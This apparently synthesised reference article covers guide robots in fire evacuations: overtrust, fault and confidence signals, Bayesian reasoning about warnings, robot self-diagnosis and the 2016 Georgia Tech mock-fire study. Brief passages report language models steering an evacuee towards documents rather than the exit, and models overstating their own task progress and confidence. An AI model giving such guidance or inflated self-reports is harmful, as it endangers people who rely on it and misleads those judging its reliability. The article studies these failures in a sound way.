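# Robots that signal their own malfunction or uncertainty during emergency evacuations

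## Guide robots, overtrust and the signals a faulty robot can give

A guide robot is a mobile robot that leads people towards an exit, or points the way, during a fire or another emergency. Roboticists have worked on them since the early 2010s, hoping to get people out of large buildings faster than signs and alarms do. But a robot can be wrong about the way out, and in several experiments most people followed a faulty robot's directions. One proposed safeguard is to have the robot announce that it has a fault, explain a mistake, or display its level of confidence. There is little direct evidence on whether such signals would keep people off a dangerous route.

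### What a guide robot does and how it goes wrong

Guide robots could address some limits of existing evacuation systems. An exit sign stays the same when the exit behind it fills with smoke, and loudspeaker announcements can be wrong. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, the roboticist Alan Wagner (2021) recalls that announcements in the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks. Many people also stay put when an alarm sounds. After the 1993 bombing of the same complex, some were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. A robot could urge such people to leave, steer them away from crowded doors and change the route as conditions change.

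In the simplest design Wagner describes, a robot drives to a fixed spot nearby, such as a corridor junction, and directs people towards an exit like a traffic officer. A team of these robots can pass evacuees from one to the next. Shepherding, in which the robot travels with people all the way to the exit, is harder to build, and as far as Wagner knew in 2021 it existed only in simulation. In the most complex design, several robots switch between the two methods as the situation changes. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) proposes a more modest aim, robots that keep out of the way of a fleeing crowd rather than guide it, and cites legal liability, ethical concerns and the danger of people following a malfunctioning robot.

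Guide robots typically need a map of the building and its exits in advance, and building work can make that map inaccurate. Wagner's worst case is a robot that leads people to an exit that no longer exists, and he recommends testing the robots yearly, like other emergency equipment. Fire also changes the building during an evacuation, and software that plans routes around it is still at an early stage. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step* (2026) describes a model, from a team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that finds safe routes on a single-storey floor plan; a multi-storey version is in development. Clutter can also trap a robot, its sensors can miss an obstacle, and its motors can stall. A robot that has lost track of its position may point the wrong way without its movements revealing the error.

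Engineers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan what robots do, which brings a less familiar kind of error. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave several models a written fire scenario with four directions to choose from, 100 times each. The hard version also mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Google's Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of trials, but directed the user to the documents in 32% and to a server room in 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older Gemini-2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. The test involved no robot, and newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to a robot built today. The error is still instructive because it occurred without any part breaking.

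A robot can report only the faults that its software detects. A stalled motor is easy to detect, but the robot may not discover that an exit has been walled up until it gets there, perhaps with people following it. A bad choice by a language model may go undetected. Any fault that the robot doesn't report, whether or not it has detected it, is a silent failure. A false warning is a fault announcement or low-confidence signal given when the robot's guidance is right. Any safeguard that relies on robots reporting on themselves will produce some silent failures and some false warnings.

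### Trust, following and overtrust

In everyday speech, "trusting a robot" can refer to what a person believes, what they do, or both. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as a belief held by the trustor, who relies on someone or something else, the trustee. The trustor believes that the trustee will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk in a situation where the trustor has something at stake. Risk here means the size of a possible loss, weighted by its probability.

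Other researchers define trust differently. John Lee and Katrina See, in influential work on automation, call it an attitude, while Roger Mayer, in work on trust between people, treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Wagner and colleagues prefer "belief" because game theory and artificial intelligence already have ways to represent beliefs and calculate with them. The term also suits the study of warnings, because new information can change a belief about probabilities. A credible warning ought to raise a person's estimate of the chance that the robot is wrong, but a model of the decision is needed to work out whether that person should then choose a different door.

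Following a robot means taking the route it indicates, which people may do whether or not they trust it. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch them. Someone who seriously doubts the catcher may lean back anyway because social pressure makes refusing feel impossible, and an onlooker would record this as an act of trust. Similarly, an evacuee who can see only smoke and a robot may follow the robot without having much confidence in it.

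Researchers still use following as their main measure of trust because people's accounts of their own behavior are not always reliable. Wagner's review notes that recordings of participants' movements often conflict with what they say they did. Wagner therefore treats the percentage of people who follow as a metric of trust, and Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, measure overtrust by how far people follow a robot's poor recommendations. In their virtual-reality design, they try to narrow the gap between following and trust that the trust fall exposes. Before the emergency starts, the robot reminds participants that they may walk wherever they like and that any visible exit will work. This addresses people who follow because they see no alternative, but it does less to address those who follow because they feel rude walking away.

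Wagner and Nayyar (2018), in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, describe overtrust as a mismatch between a person's trust and the true risk. Holbrook and colleagues take from that work the definition that a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the harm that could come from following it, the chance that its recommendation is wrong, or both. These two misjudgments call for different messages: "I may be lost" addresses the chance of error, while "this corridor may lead into the fire" addresses the harm. An evacuee could accept that the robot may be lost and still follow it, thinking that the worst outcome is a detour.

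By this definition, overtrust is an error in the person's estimate, whatever the outcome. Suppose a robot is right nine times in ten. A person who judges this correctly, sees no better option and follows the robot on the one occasion when it is wrong has been unlucky, but has not overtrusted it. Counting how many people follow the robot cannot distinguish overtrust from bad luck. This is one reason experimenters first let participants see the robot make mistakes, or place a plainly marked exit in view.

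Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the robot's reliability, which can require raising trust as well as lowering it. A guide robot can't help people who don't follow it, and Wagner cites another group's evacuation trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. A robot that warned people off at the slightest doubt would make this problem worse. Researchers have paid less attention to overtrust. *Overtrusting robots* (2021), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop at a robotics conference, found little work on what happens when people trust robots too much and no shared framework for studying it.

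### What a faulty robot can signal

A robot can signal trouble through speech, a screen, lights or arm movements. What the signal refers to and when it comes matter more than the channel. An apology refers to a past mistake, whereas a fault announcement may concern the direction in which the robot is currently pointing. The sentences in the table are illustrations, and the last column gives the effect one would expect from the content alone, before any experiment.

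| Signal | When it comes | Sample sentence | Expected effect on following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault announcement | When the robot registers a fault or an error | "My map is wrong. Do not follow me. Use the marked exit." | Discourages it |
| Explanation of an error | After a mistake | "I took a wrong turn because a door on my route was shut." | Usually invites it |
| Apology | After a mistake | "I am sorry that I led you to the wrong room." | Invites it |
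| Confidence display | Throughout the guidance | "I am 40 per cent sure that this exit is clear." | Depends on the level and on the alternatives |
| Withdrawal of guidance | At the alarm, or when a fault appears | "I can no longer guide you. I am shutting down." | Discourages it, since there is nothing left to follow |

Apologies are a form of trust repair, the attempt to restore trust after an error. Jared Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, reports on a study of four trust repair strategies: apologies, denials, explanations and promises of trustworthiness. These strategies make sense for a robot that went wrong once and now works. If the robot is still faulty, a successful apology does harm because it persuades people to follow the robot again when they should leave it. Trust dampening is the attempt to lower trust that exceeds the robot's reliability,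 and its most direct form is announcing a fault.

A robot's explanation for a wrong turn may raise or lower trust, depending on the cause it gives. "A door on my route was shut" suggests that the trouble is over, while "My map is two years old" gives the listener a reason to doubt every later direction as well. Wagner's review suggests that a robot's ability to explain its directions may help determine whether people follow it, and also mentions explanations as a means of preventing overtrust.

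Fault announcements that only admit a past error are similarly ambiguous. Someone who hears "I made a wrong turn" during a calm tour of the building may conclude that the robot detects and corrects its mistakes, and therefore trust it more. A warning about the present route is less open to this interpretation, especially if it includes an instruction.

The instruction matters because evacuees, as Wagner and colleagues point out, have no control over the robot and must choose between its directions and their own intuition. A machine operator who gets a warning, by contrast, can often take over the controls. If the robot says only "I am malfunctioning", evacuees can no longer rely on its directions and have only their intuition. Adding "Use the marked exit" gives them an alternative, provided that the robot's fault does not also make that advice wrong.

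A robot's bluntest signal is to withdraw its guidance, whether by just lowering the arms it points with or by shutting down completely. In the comparison group of Holbrook and colleagues' design, the robot announces, "There is an emergency, I will power down", and then shuts down. The announcement contains no admission of fault and no exit recommendation. If the robot's guidance was good, the evacuee loses all of it, whereas a low-confidence light leaves the directions available to someone who has nothing better.

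Any of these messages would conflict with how designers want guide robots to look and behave. Wagner's design principles call for an authoritative machine, with police-style beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands, because hesitant evacuees may need to hear an order. Interactions should also be short, without long explanations, and people should be able to understand the directions regardless of age or native language. A warning from such a robot would have to counter, within a few seconds, the impression of authority that the rest of the design is meant to create. Yet Wagner's first principle is to do no harm, which means that a robot must not mistakenly direct people towards danger, and that having no robot is better than having one that may add to the risk.

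### Robinette's proposal and what experiments have tested

The demand for robots that warn people not to follow them grew out of an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In a mock fire, which the researchers reported in 2016, 37 of 42 volunteers followed a guide robot's directions and only three left by the marked exit, although many of the volunteers had seen the robot perform badly minutes earlier. Paul Robinette, the engineer who led the study, said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that robots need to be able to "tell people when they should not be trusted". For Robinette, this meant that a robot has to recognise when it has made an error, or when people expect something of it that it cannot do, and get that information to the people who need it.

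Robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", according to a passage from the research paper quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). Nobody can promise a perfect robot, so robots need to signal their malfunctions. The team planned to study how robots might show the level of trust they deserve, according to Georgia Tech's announcement, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Such a signal would be closer to a confidence display than to an alarm. Wagner, who worked on the experiment, said in the announcement that the team had set out to ask whether people would trust rescue robots, but that the more important question might now be how to keep people from trusting them too much.

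Ten years later, few experiments have tested such a warning. Most have tested whether people still follow a robot that fails without warning, or whether messages can regain their trust afterward. A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, comes closer. According to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026), nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes. But in the design that Holbrook and colleagues, several of them at Merced, published three years earlier, the robot admits its confusion during a quiet tour, then asks people to follow it once the shooting starts. A direct test of Robinette's proposal would have the robot tell people not to rely on its directions while the alarm is sounding, and compare them with people who get the same directions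 without the warning.

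## Theory: when a warning should change a person's choice of exit

When a guide robot says that it may be lost, an evacuee should leave it only if another door is more likely to lead to safety. That depends on how often the robot is wrong, how often it warns without cause, and what the evacuee knows about the building. Game theory and some arithmetic can show what a well-informed person should do, which gives researchers a standard for judging behaviour in experiments. Few people in an emergency have the figures or the time to work it out.

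### The evacuee's decision as a matrix

Wagner and colleagues represent a decision to trust as an outcome matrix, a table from game theory that lists the actions open to each party and the value of every combination. The trustor acts first, choosing a trusting action or an untrusting one. The trustee then maintains the trust or violates it. In a fire the trustor is the evacuee, and the trusting action is to follow the robot. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013), in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, put rough values on the evacuee's outcomes:

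| | Robot guides safely | Robot does not guide safely |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuee follows | 0 | −20 |
| Evacuee ignores the robot | −5 | −5 |

The −20 stands for the harm of remaining in the disaster area, and the −5 for having to search for an exit without help. The matrix records only consequences, so a robot that gets lost on the way to a safe exit counts as an unsafe guide.

For Wagner and colleagues, a situation demands trust if the trustor has to act before knowing what the trustee will do and four conditions hold:

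1. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the outcome depends on what the trustee does.
2. If the trustor takes the untrusting action, the outcome does not depend on the trustee.
3. For the trustor, maintained trust is better than not trusting, which is better than violated trust.
4. The trustor believes, with a high enough probability, that the trustee will maintain the trust.

The values in the table satisfy the first three conditions. The fourth depends on the evacuee's opinion of the robot, and a credible warning can make it fail. If it fails, an evacuee who keeps following the robot no longer trusts it in the model's sense.

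The conditions match the ordinary use of the word "trust" fairly well. Wagner and colleagues gave 128 people short stories about investments, hiring and finding the way. When a story met the conditions, 93% of the answers agreed that the character's choice involved trust. When a story broke them, only 66% agreed that the choice did not involve trust. Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, also tested the conditions with mazes and found a weaker correlation, 0.41 compared with 0.59 for the stories.

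An evacuee who follows the robot could lose 20 points, the difference between having a safe guide and an unsafe one. The risk is that loss multiplied by its probability, so a robot that is wrong 10% of the time carries a risk of 2. The evacuee compares this with the risk they are willing to bear, which varies with the person and the kind of danger. Someone who goes purely by averages will bear a risk of up to 5, because searching alone loses 5 points anyway. For that person, following makes sense as long as the chance of a fault is below 25%.

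That limit depends on the surroundings. In *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard separate the danger people perceive in the building from the danger they associate with the robot's looks and actions. They expect smoke or gunshots to make people more willing to follow the robot in most situations, and a visible mistake, such as a collision, to make them less willing. If thick smoke raised the loss from searching alone from 5 to 15, the limit would rise to 75%, and a robot would be worth following even if it were more likely to be wrong than right.

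In the 2013 paper, Robinette and colleagues drew a separate matrix for overly trusting evacuees, who think following the robot carries no risk. If they expect no loss from following it, the risk they see stays at zero however likely a fault is, so a warning that mentions only the fault will not change their choice.

### Two exits and one warning

Suppose the robot points to one exit and the evacuee knows another, perhaps the one they entered by. The fire may have blocked the known exit, so its probability of being passable is 0.7. For simplicity, assume both exits are equally good if passable and equally bad if not. The evacuee should then choose whichever is more likely to be passable, which means they should stop following the robot once the chance of a fault exceeds 30%.

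Suppose also that the robot's directions are right 90% of the time. It warns in 80% of the cases where they are wrong and in 5% of the cases where they are right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a fault after a warning:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64

Counting the cases in 1,000 evacuations shows how the figure is calculated. The right-hand column repeats the count for a robot that gives false warnings 30% of the times it is working properly.

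| Out of 1,000 evacuations | 5% false warnings | 30% false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions, with a warning | 80 | 80 |
| Right directions, with a warning | 45 | 270 |
| Wrong directions, in silence | 20 | 20 |
| Right directions, in silence | 855 | 630 |
| Chance of a fault after a warning | 64% | 23% |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 2.3% | 3.1% |

If a working robot gives a false warning 5% of the time, a warning raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 64%. Following the robot would then succeed only 36% of the time, compared with 70% for the known exit, so the evacuee should take the known exit. If the false warning rate is 30%, a warning raises the chance of a fault only to 23%. Following the robot would still succeed 77% of the time, so it remains the better choice. The outcome matrix also favors following, but narrowly, because 23% is just under its limit of 25%.

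So following a robot after it has warned of a fault is not always overtrust. Someone who correctly puts the chance of a fault at 23% has made no error, but someone who still thinks it is about 10% after hearing the more reliable warning has underestimated the risk. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they fix how reliable the warnings are and tell participants that reliability.

In this example, a warning should change the choice of exit only if false warnings occur in fewer than about 21% of sound cases. A more reliable robot needs a more reliable warning system. If the robot's directions are right 99% of the time, a warning with the original 80% detection rate and 5% false-warning rate raises the chance of a fault from 1% to only 14%. Most warnings are then false, because sound cases far outnumber faulty ones, so the evacuee should keep following the robot.

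Good warnings have a limited benefit. If 1,000 evacuees always follow the robot, 900 choose a passable exit. If they follow it when it is silent and switch to another exit when it warns them, about 942 choose a passable one, assuming 5% false warnings. With 30% false warnings, evacuees do best to ignore the warnings, so the number stays at 900.

These calculations assume that the robot's fault is independent of the state of the known exit, which is the model's second condition. That may not hold in a real fire, because smoke that fills the known corridor could also interfere with the robot's sensors. A warning would then be evidence against both exits.

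### Silence and false warnings

If a robot is known to warn of most faults and gives no warning, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 2%. People should therefore trust a silent robot of this kind more than an equally reliable robot with no warning system, even when the silent robot is in fact failing.

This can lead people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a marked exit is in view and passable with probability 0.95. If the robot is right 90% of the time and never warns, the evacuee should take the marked exit. If the robot can warn but stays silent, its exit is nearly 98% likely to be passable, so the evacuee should follow it. On average the warning system still helps, raising the number who choose a passable exit from 950 in 1,000 to about 974. But in the 20 evacuations where the robot fails silently, people follow it to an impassable exit because it did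 not warn them.

Research on alarms calls these two responses compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (holding back when it does not). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied both in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students watched for faulty products using an alarm that was sometimes wrong and that they could not check. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

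When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 participants acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90%, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some alarms, and three acted on nearly every one. Ignoring most alarms was rational in this task because a wrong response lost as much as a right one gained. If the other exit is nearly as good, an evacuee loses more by ignoring a true warning than by heeding a false one, and so should respond to less reliable warnings.

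Participants also relied on silence. When silence was right more than 80% of the time, all of them left the product alone in almost every case where no alarm sounded. False alarms can weaken this reliance too. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that they affected both how people responded to alerts and how far they relaxed their precautions when there was no alert. If a robot often warns without cause, people could therefore trust its silence less than they should.

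The cry-wolf effect shrank greatly when Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but adding another task did. An evacuee might be able to check a robot's warning against a visible exit sign, although people fleeing a fire have much else to attend to.

The students had another advantage over evacuees, because they practised on 100 trials with feedback and were then told the alarm's true error rates. Someone who first meets a guide robot during a fire cannot know whether its false-warning rate is 5% or 30%, or even that it can give warnings. Office workers who have taken part in drills with the robot would know more about its warnings.

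### What the robot has to detect

The rates of 80% and 5% in the example describe how well the robot diagnoses itself. To reach them, the robot would have to detect broken hardware, a wrong estimate of its own position, unfamiliar surroundings and errors in its map.

Hardware faults are the easiest to handle, because a broken sensor often produces readings that conflict with the rest. *3-D Relative Localization for Multi-Robot Systems with Angle and Self-Displacement Measurements* (2026) describes a system for teams of robots that measure one another's positions. The system treats an isolated odd reading as noise and diagnoses a sensor failure only if the measurement stays abnormal over several consecutive time steps. Waiting avoids false warnings but delays the warning when a sensor has failed.

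Position is harder. A robot normally tracks its location by updating a known starting point as it moves. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with global localisation, in which the robot starts with little information about where it is, and with the "kidnapped robot" problem. In the latter, somebody moves the robot but its software doesn't register the change, so it continues from a badly wrong position. A crowd that pushes a guide robot round a corner might have the same effect, and the robot would then point in the wrong direction with no sign of uncertainty.

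A robot that has lost track of its position can take longer to recover it than an evacuee can wait. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), researchers picked up a robot and put it down at ten places in a laboratory and ten in a flat. A standard localisation program recovered the robot's position in seven of the ten laboratory trials and two of the ten in the flat, taking about a minute on average. The researchers' own method succeeded every time, in under a second in the laboratory and about 12 seconds in the flat. The researchers helped the standard program by triggering its search as soon as they put the robot down. In an evacuation, the robot would first have to detect that something was wrong.

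Robots that navigate with language models may not notice when they are lost. In the simulated city of *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), robots following instructions often failed to notice this and kept moving forward until the trial ended.

Engineers detect unfamiliar surroundings by comparing what the robot sees with what it saw in training. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds such a detector to the navigation software of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The software compresses each camera image into a set of numbers and scores how far they depart from the normal pattern. In 20 trials of each kind of failure, it detected every blacked-out camera, every dead end and every obstruction that the robot could back out of. It also detected 90% of the obstacles that suddenly appeared at close range.

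A detector of this kind responds to unfamiliar input, which is only loosely related to whether the robot is wrong about the exit. Smoke would probably be unfamiliar to a robot trained in clear air. If the robot then warned people in every fire, the warning would not help them judge whether its route was right.

With a wrong map, by contrast, nothing may seem wrong until the robot reaches the walled-up exit. Some map errors do produce signs. *NavHarness* (2026) includes logs of a map that merged two half-levels of a house, and of an estimated position that jumped as the robot entered an unmapped area. According to one note, a marker can be accurate all day and out of date the next. Old features can also make one place resemble another, according to *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026), so an outdated map may make the robot lose track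 of its position.

Robots that read signs instead of relying on a map can misread them. In an analysis of failures in real buildings, *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) attributed a third of the causes to incorrect detections and another 27% to missed ones. The software often mistook posters for directional signs or room labels. A hardware check would not have caught these errors because every component was working.

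One shortcut for monitoring a robot is to ask the model that controls it how the task is going. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight current models that handle both images and text, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini. Each model attempted 100 tasks in simulated indoor scenes, a quarter of them navigation tasks, and repeatedly reported its progress and confidence. The researchers sometimes interfered, for instance by stopping a movement early or making the simulated robot drop what it held.

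Late in a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to detect when earlier progress had been undone. After the researchers' interference made one model drop a mop it had picked up, the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. In all eight models, reported confidence still tended to be higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones, so it was of some use. A simple statistical correction brought it closer to actual accuracy. Without a correction, a confidence figure shown to evacuees would usually be too high.

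### Setting the threshold for a warning

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a warning. A common method is conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, apply it to software that follows spoken-style directions through photographed buildings, such as "enter the second door". It works like this:

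1. Run the software on a set of calibration cases where the right move is known, and score how badly the right move fits the software's own prediction each time.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and rank the scores. With 99 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. In a new case, keep every possible move whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same conditions as the calibration cases, the set of remaining moves contains the right one at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the software's probabilities are unreliable. The robot can proceed if one move remains and is unsure if several do. *CovNav* (2026) applies the same idea to the yes-or-no question of whether a robot is likely to find its target near a given object. If the set contains both answers or neither, the robot switches to slower reasoning. A guide robot could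 show a low-confidence signal at that point.

Calibration is harder for a route than for a single move because each turn affects what the robot sees next. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated on separate steps, the moves left open included the right one at only about 85% of steps in one test, below the target of 90%. Calibrating on the worst score from each whole route raised this coverage to more than 96%, but also raised the average number of moves left open from 2.6 to 6.7. The guarantee for whole routes held when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, but in buildings new to the software, coverage fell below the target in five of six set-ups.

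In the same study, one navigation program completed 71.2% of its routes without help. Its success rate rose to 76.9% when it asked for help at 6.4% of steps, to 91.1% at 32.3% of steps, and to 98.8% at 68.7% of steps. The help came from a simulation that always gave the right move, whereas evacuees don't always know the right move. A guide robot that expressed doubt at two out of three steps would also give them little reason to follow it even when it was right.

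Failure detectors often apply conformal prediction to successful runs instead. They learn what a normal score looks like and flag anything more extreme. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that the guarantee limits how often the detector wrongly flags a successful run, but not how many failures it misses. In the evacuation example, engineers can choose the 5% false-warning rate in advance, but they have to measure the 80% on real faults.

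The 5% guarantee may not hold in a fire. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, cautions that the guarantee does not strictly hold once hardware wears, sensors drift or the environment changes. Heat, smoke and a running crowd would be a large change from calibration in calm conditions.

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false warnings. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) measured this tradeoff in 2,000 simulated robot journeys. Giving dangerous events more weight in training increased the share of them that a simple statistical model caught, from 85.1% to 99.8%, but false positives rose from 14.3% to 49.9%. Ferzana concludes that most of the gain came from making the model more cautious rather than better at telling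 danger from safety.

Ferzana's dangerous events were near-misses with obstacles, but the models' detection and false-alarm rates can illustrate the choice between the two exits. With the less cautious model, a warning would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to 40%, enough to justify switching to the known exit. With the more cautious model, a warning would raise it to only 18%, so the evacuee should keep following the robot. That model would catch almost every fault, so silence would almost rule one out, but its warnings would be useless because they wouldn't change the evacuee's choice. Better models reduce this trade-off. One of the more complex ones in the study caught 99.8% of dangerous events with few false alarms.

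A single detection rate can also obscure large differences between types of fault. A robot that warns of 80% of its faults might report nearly every dead camera but very few outdated maps. If that robot gives no warning, a person has good evidence that its camera works but almost no evidence that the exit still exists.

### From a sound warning to a change of route

People may keep following the robot even if it detects the fault and its warning justifies a change of exit. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organise research on workplace warnings around the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel, such as speech or a light. The receiver must notice the message and attend to it long enough to take it in. The next stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. A warning that fails at one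 stage may never reach the next. In Wogalter et al. (2002), past experience and the characteristics of the source and channel also influence attitudes and motivation.

A warning can affect a person's choice of exit only if the person notices it. A siren can drown out speech, and smoke can hide a light. The robot itself is at least a good place for a warning. Wagner and colleagues report that in the staged fire at Georgia Tech, many participants focused almost entirely on the robot and did not notice the exit sign. "Use the marked exit" may therefore refer to an exit the listener has not seen.

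A warning such as "localisation error" will mean little to most office workers. A number is shorter, but someone who hears "40% sure" still has to work out whether 40% is good enough. The effects of such displays have mostly been measured outside emergencies.

To believe the warning, the evacuee has to trust a robot that says it is unreliable. The warning can still be correct, because the speech and fault-detection software can work perfectly while the map is wrong. But people in the corridor cannot see which part has failed, and earlier false warnings may have taught regular users to discount the message.

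For a warning to change someone's choice of exit, they must connect it to the route they are on now. C-HIP has no separate stage for this, but a model of warnings from a moving robot needs one, because people can take an admission of error to refer to an earlier turn. Some may not have noticed the earlier failure, as happened in online simulations.

A person can understand and believe the warning but not act on it because they see nowhere better to go. In the maze experiments that Wagner and colleagues describe, some participants who distrusted the robot continued to use it because they thought it was better than no guidance. They may have been right, according to the two-exit calculation.

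A robot can also contradict its own warning. Robinette and colleagues added arms to their designs so that the robots could use emergency responders' gestures. They expected these gestures to make the direction clearer and following the robot seem less risky. If such a robot says "Do not follow me" while its arm still points down the corridor, the evacuee has to guess whether the speech or the gesture is the malfunction.

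A pointing arm has several advantages over a spoken warning. It keeps pointing after the sentence has ended, it requires no shared language, and a siren does not drown it out. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people under stress may fix on the most obvious route, which in the staged fire was the one the robot indicated. If they are right, a spoken warning may have little effect until the pointing stops. The robot should therefore lower its arms and switch off any arrows before it speaks. If a stalled motor prevents it from lowering an arm, the warning has to mention the arm: "Ignore my arm. Use the marked exit behind you."

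## Staged emergencies with physical robots

In 2016, researchers at Georgia Tech told participants in one part of an experiment that their guide robot had broken down. Minutes later a smoke alarm went off, and the robot appeared in the corridor with its lights on, pointing to an exit. This part of the experiment is the most directly relevant to warnings, but only about five people took part in it. A larger experiment at Pennsylvania State University in 2023 measured how readily people follow a guide robot during an alarm, but did not focus on the robot's faults.

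### The fire at Georgia Tech

Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner reported the 2016 experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Their volunteers, most of them college students, did not know there would be an emergency. A hidden researcher drove a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and each volunteer followed it to a conference room.

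The main study compared two versions of this walk. The robot led 13 people straight to the room and another 13 by a roundabout route meant to show that it was unreliable. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, the robot led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

Participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointed its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs, was in a different direction.

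All 26 participants who left the conference room and met the robot followed it. The technology site Ubergizmo (2016) adds that the main study began with 30 people. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others heard the alarm but stayed in the room, so they are not counted in the 26.

The researchers had expected that being led on a roundabout route would discourage people from following the robot, as it had in their online simulations, but it did not. Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most participants reported noticing the robot's early mistake and followed it anyway, so inattention does not explain the result. However, the group had only 13 people. Even if one person in five would abandon a robot after such a walk, all 13 would follow it about 5% of the time.

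These 13 people also may not have made a mistake. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the smoke was in the corridor they had come through. Someone avoiding the entrance because of the smoke could sensibly have gone the other way even without the robot. The main study shows that people followed the robot despite its bad record, but it cannot show that they overtrusted it.

### Three attempts to put people off

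After this result, the team tested three more conditions with another 16 people. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list five participants for the immobilised robot and six for incorrect guidance, which leaves five of the 42 participants for the broken robot.

| Condition | People | What set it apart | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance | 13 | The robot led them straight to the room | None |
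| Circuitous guidance | 13 | The robot entered a wrong room and circled twice | None |
| Broken robot | 5 | The robot stopped, and an experimenter said that it had broken down | Probably none |
| Immobilised robot | 5 | The robot could not move | Probably at least one |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | In the emergency the robot pointed to a dark room that furniture blocked | Two at most |

The last three entries in the right-hand column are inferences from the published totals. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so of the 16 people in the extra conditions, 11 must have followed it, two waited and three left.

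According to the paper's abstract, most of the six people directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, so at most two did. At least one of the three people who left that way must have been in another group. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, that only errors during the emergency itself had persuaded anyone not to follow the robot. If that is right, anyone from another group who left that way was facing the immobilised robot, and all five people who had heard that the robot was broken followed it anyway.

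At least two of the six headed for the dark room, since at least four did not leave by the marked exit and no more than two people in the whole experiment waited. Those who headed for the room are the clearest candidates for overtrust in the experiment. They could see that the robot was pointing into the dark, and they knew at least one other way out because they had just used it.

The totals are slightly uncertain. In their 2018 article, Wagner and colleagues count 29 people who had seen the robot fail in some way, 27 of whom followed it or stood by it. That leaves two who did neither, while Robinette counts three. The study is small enough that this difference of one person changes how much anyone can conclude about timing.

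The quoted passage implies that all the leavers were among the 11 people who saw the robot fail during the emergency. If those failures had no effect on who left, three leavers out of 42 people would all be in that group only 1.4% of the time. With two leavers, the probability is 6.4%, which most researchers would not find convincing. The team also added the extra conditions after seeing the main result, rather than randomly assigning people to all five.

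There is some evidence that a robot's failure matters more if it happens while people are choosing an exit than if it happened a few minutes earlier. That would favour giving warnings during the alarm. But when a robot points at a dark, cluttered room, people can also see that the route is bad. Someone who hears "I may be lost" while looking down an ordinary corridor has only the warning to go on, and the experiment did not test whether that would be enough.

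### A notice from a person and a notice from the robot

In the broken-robot condition, participants heard about a fault only from an experimenter, before the alarm. The experimenter could hardly mention exits, because the researchers were concealing the coming emergency. Participants would have taken the notice as an explanation of why the walk had stopped.

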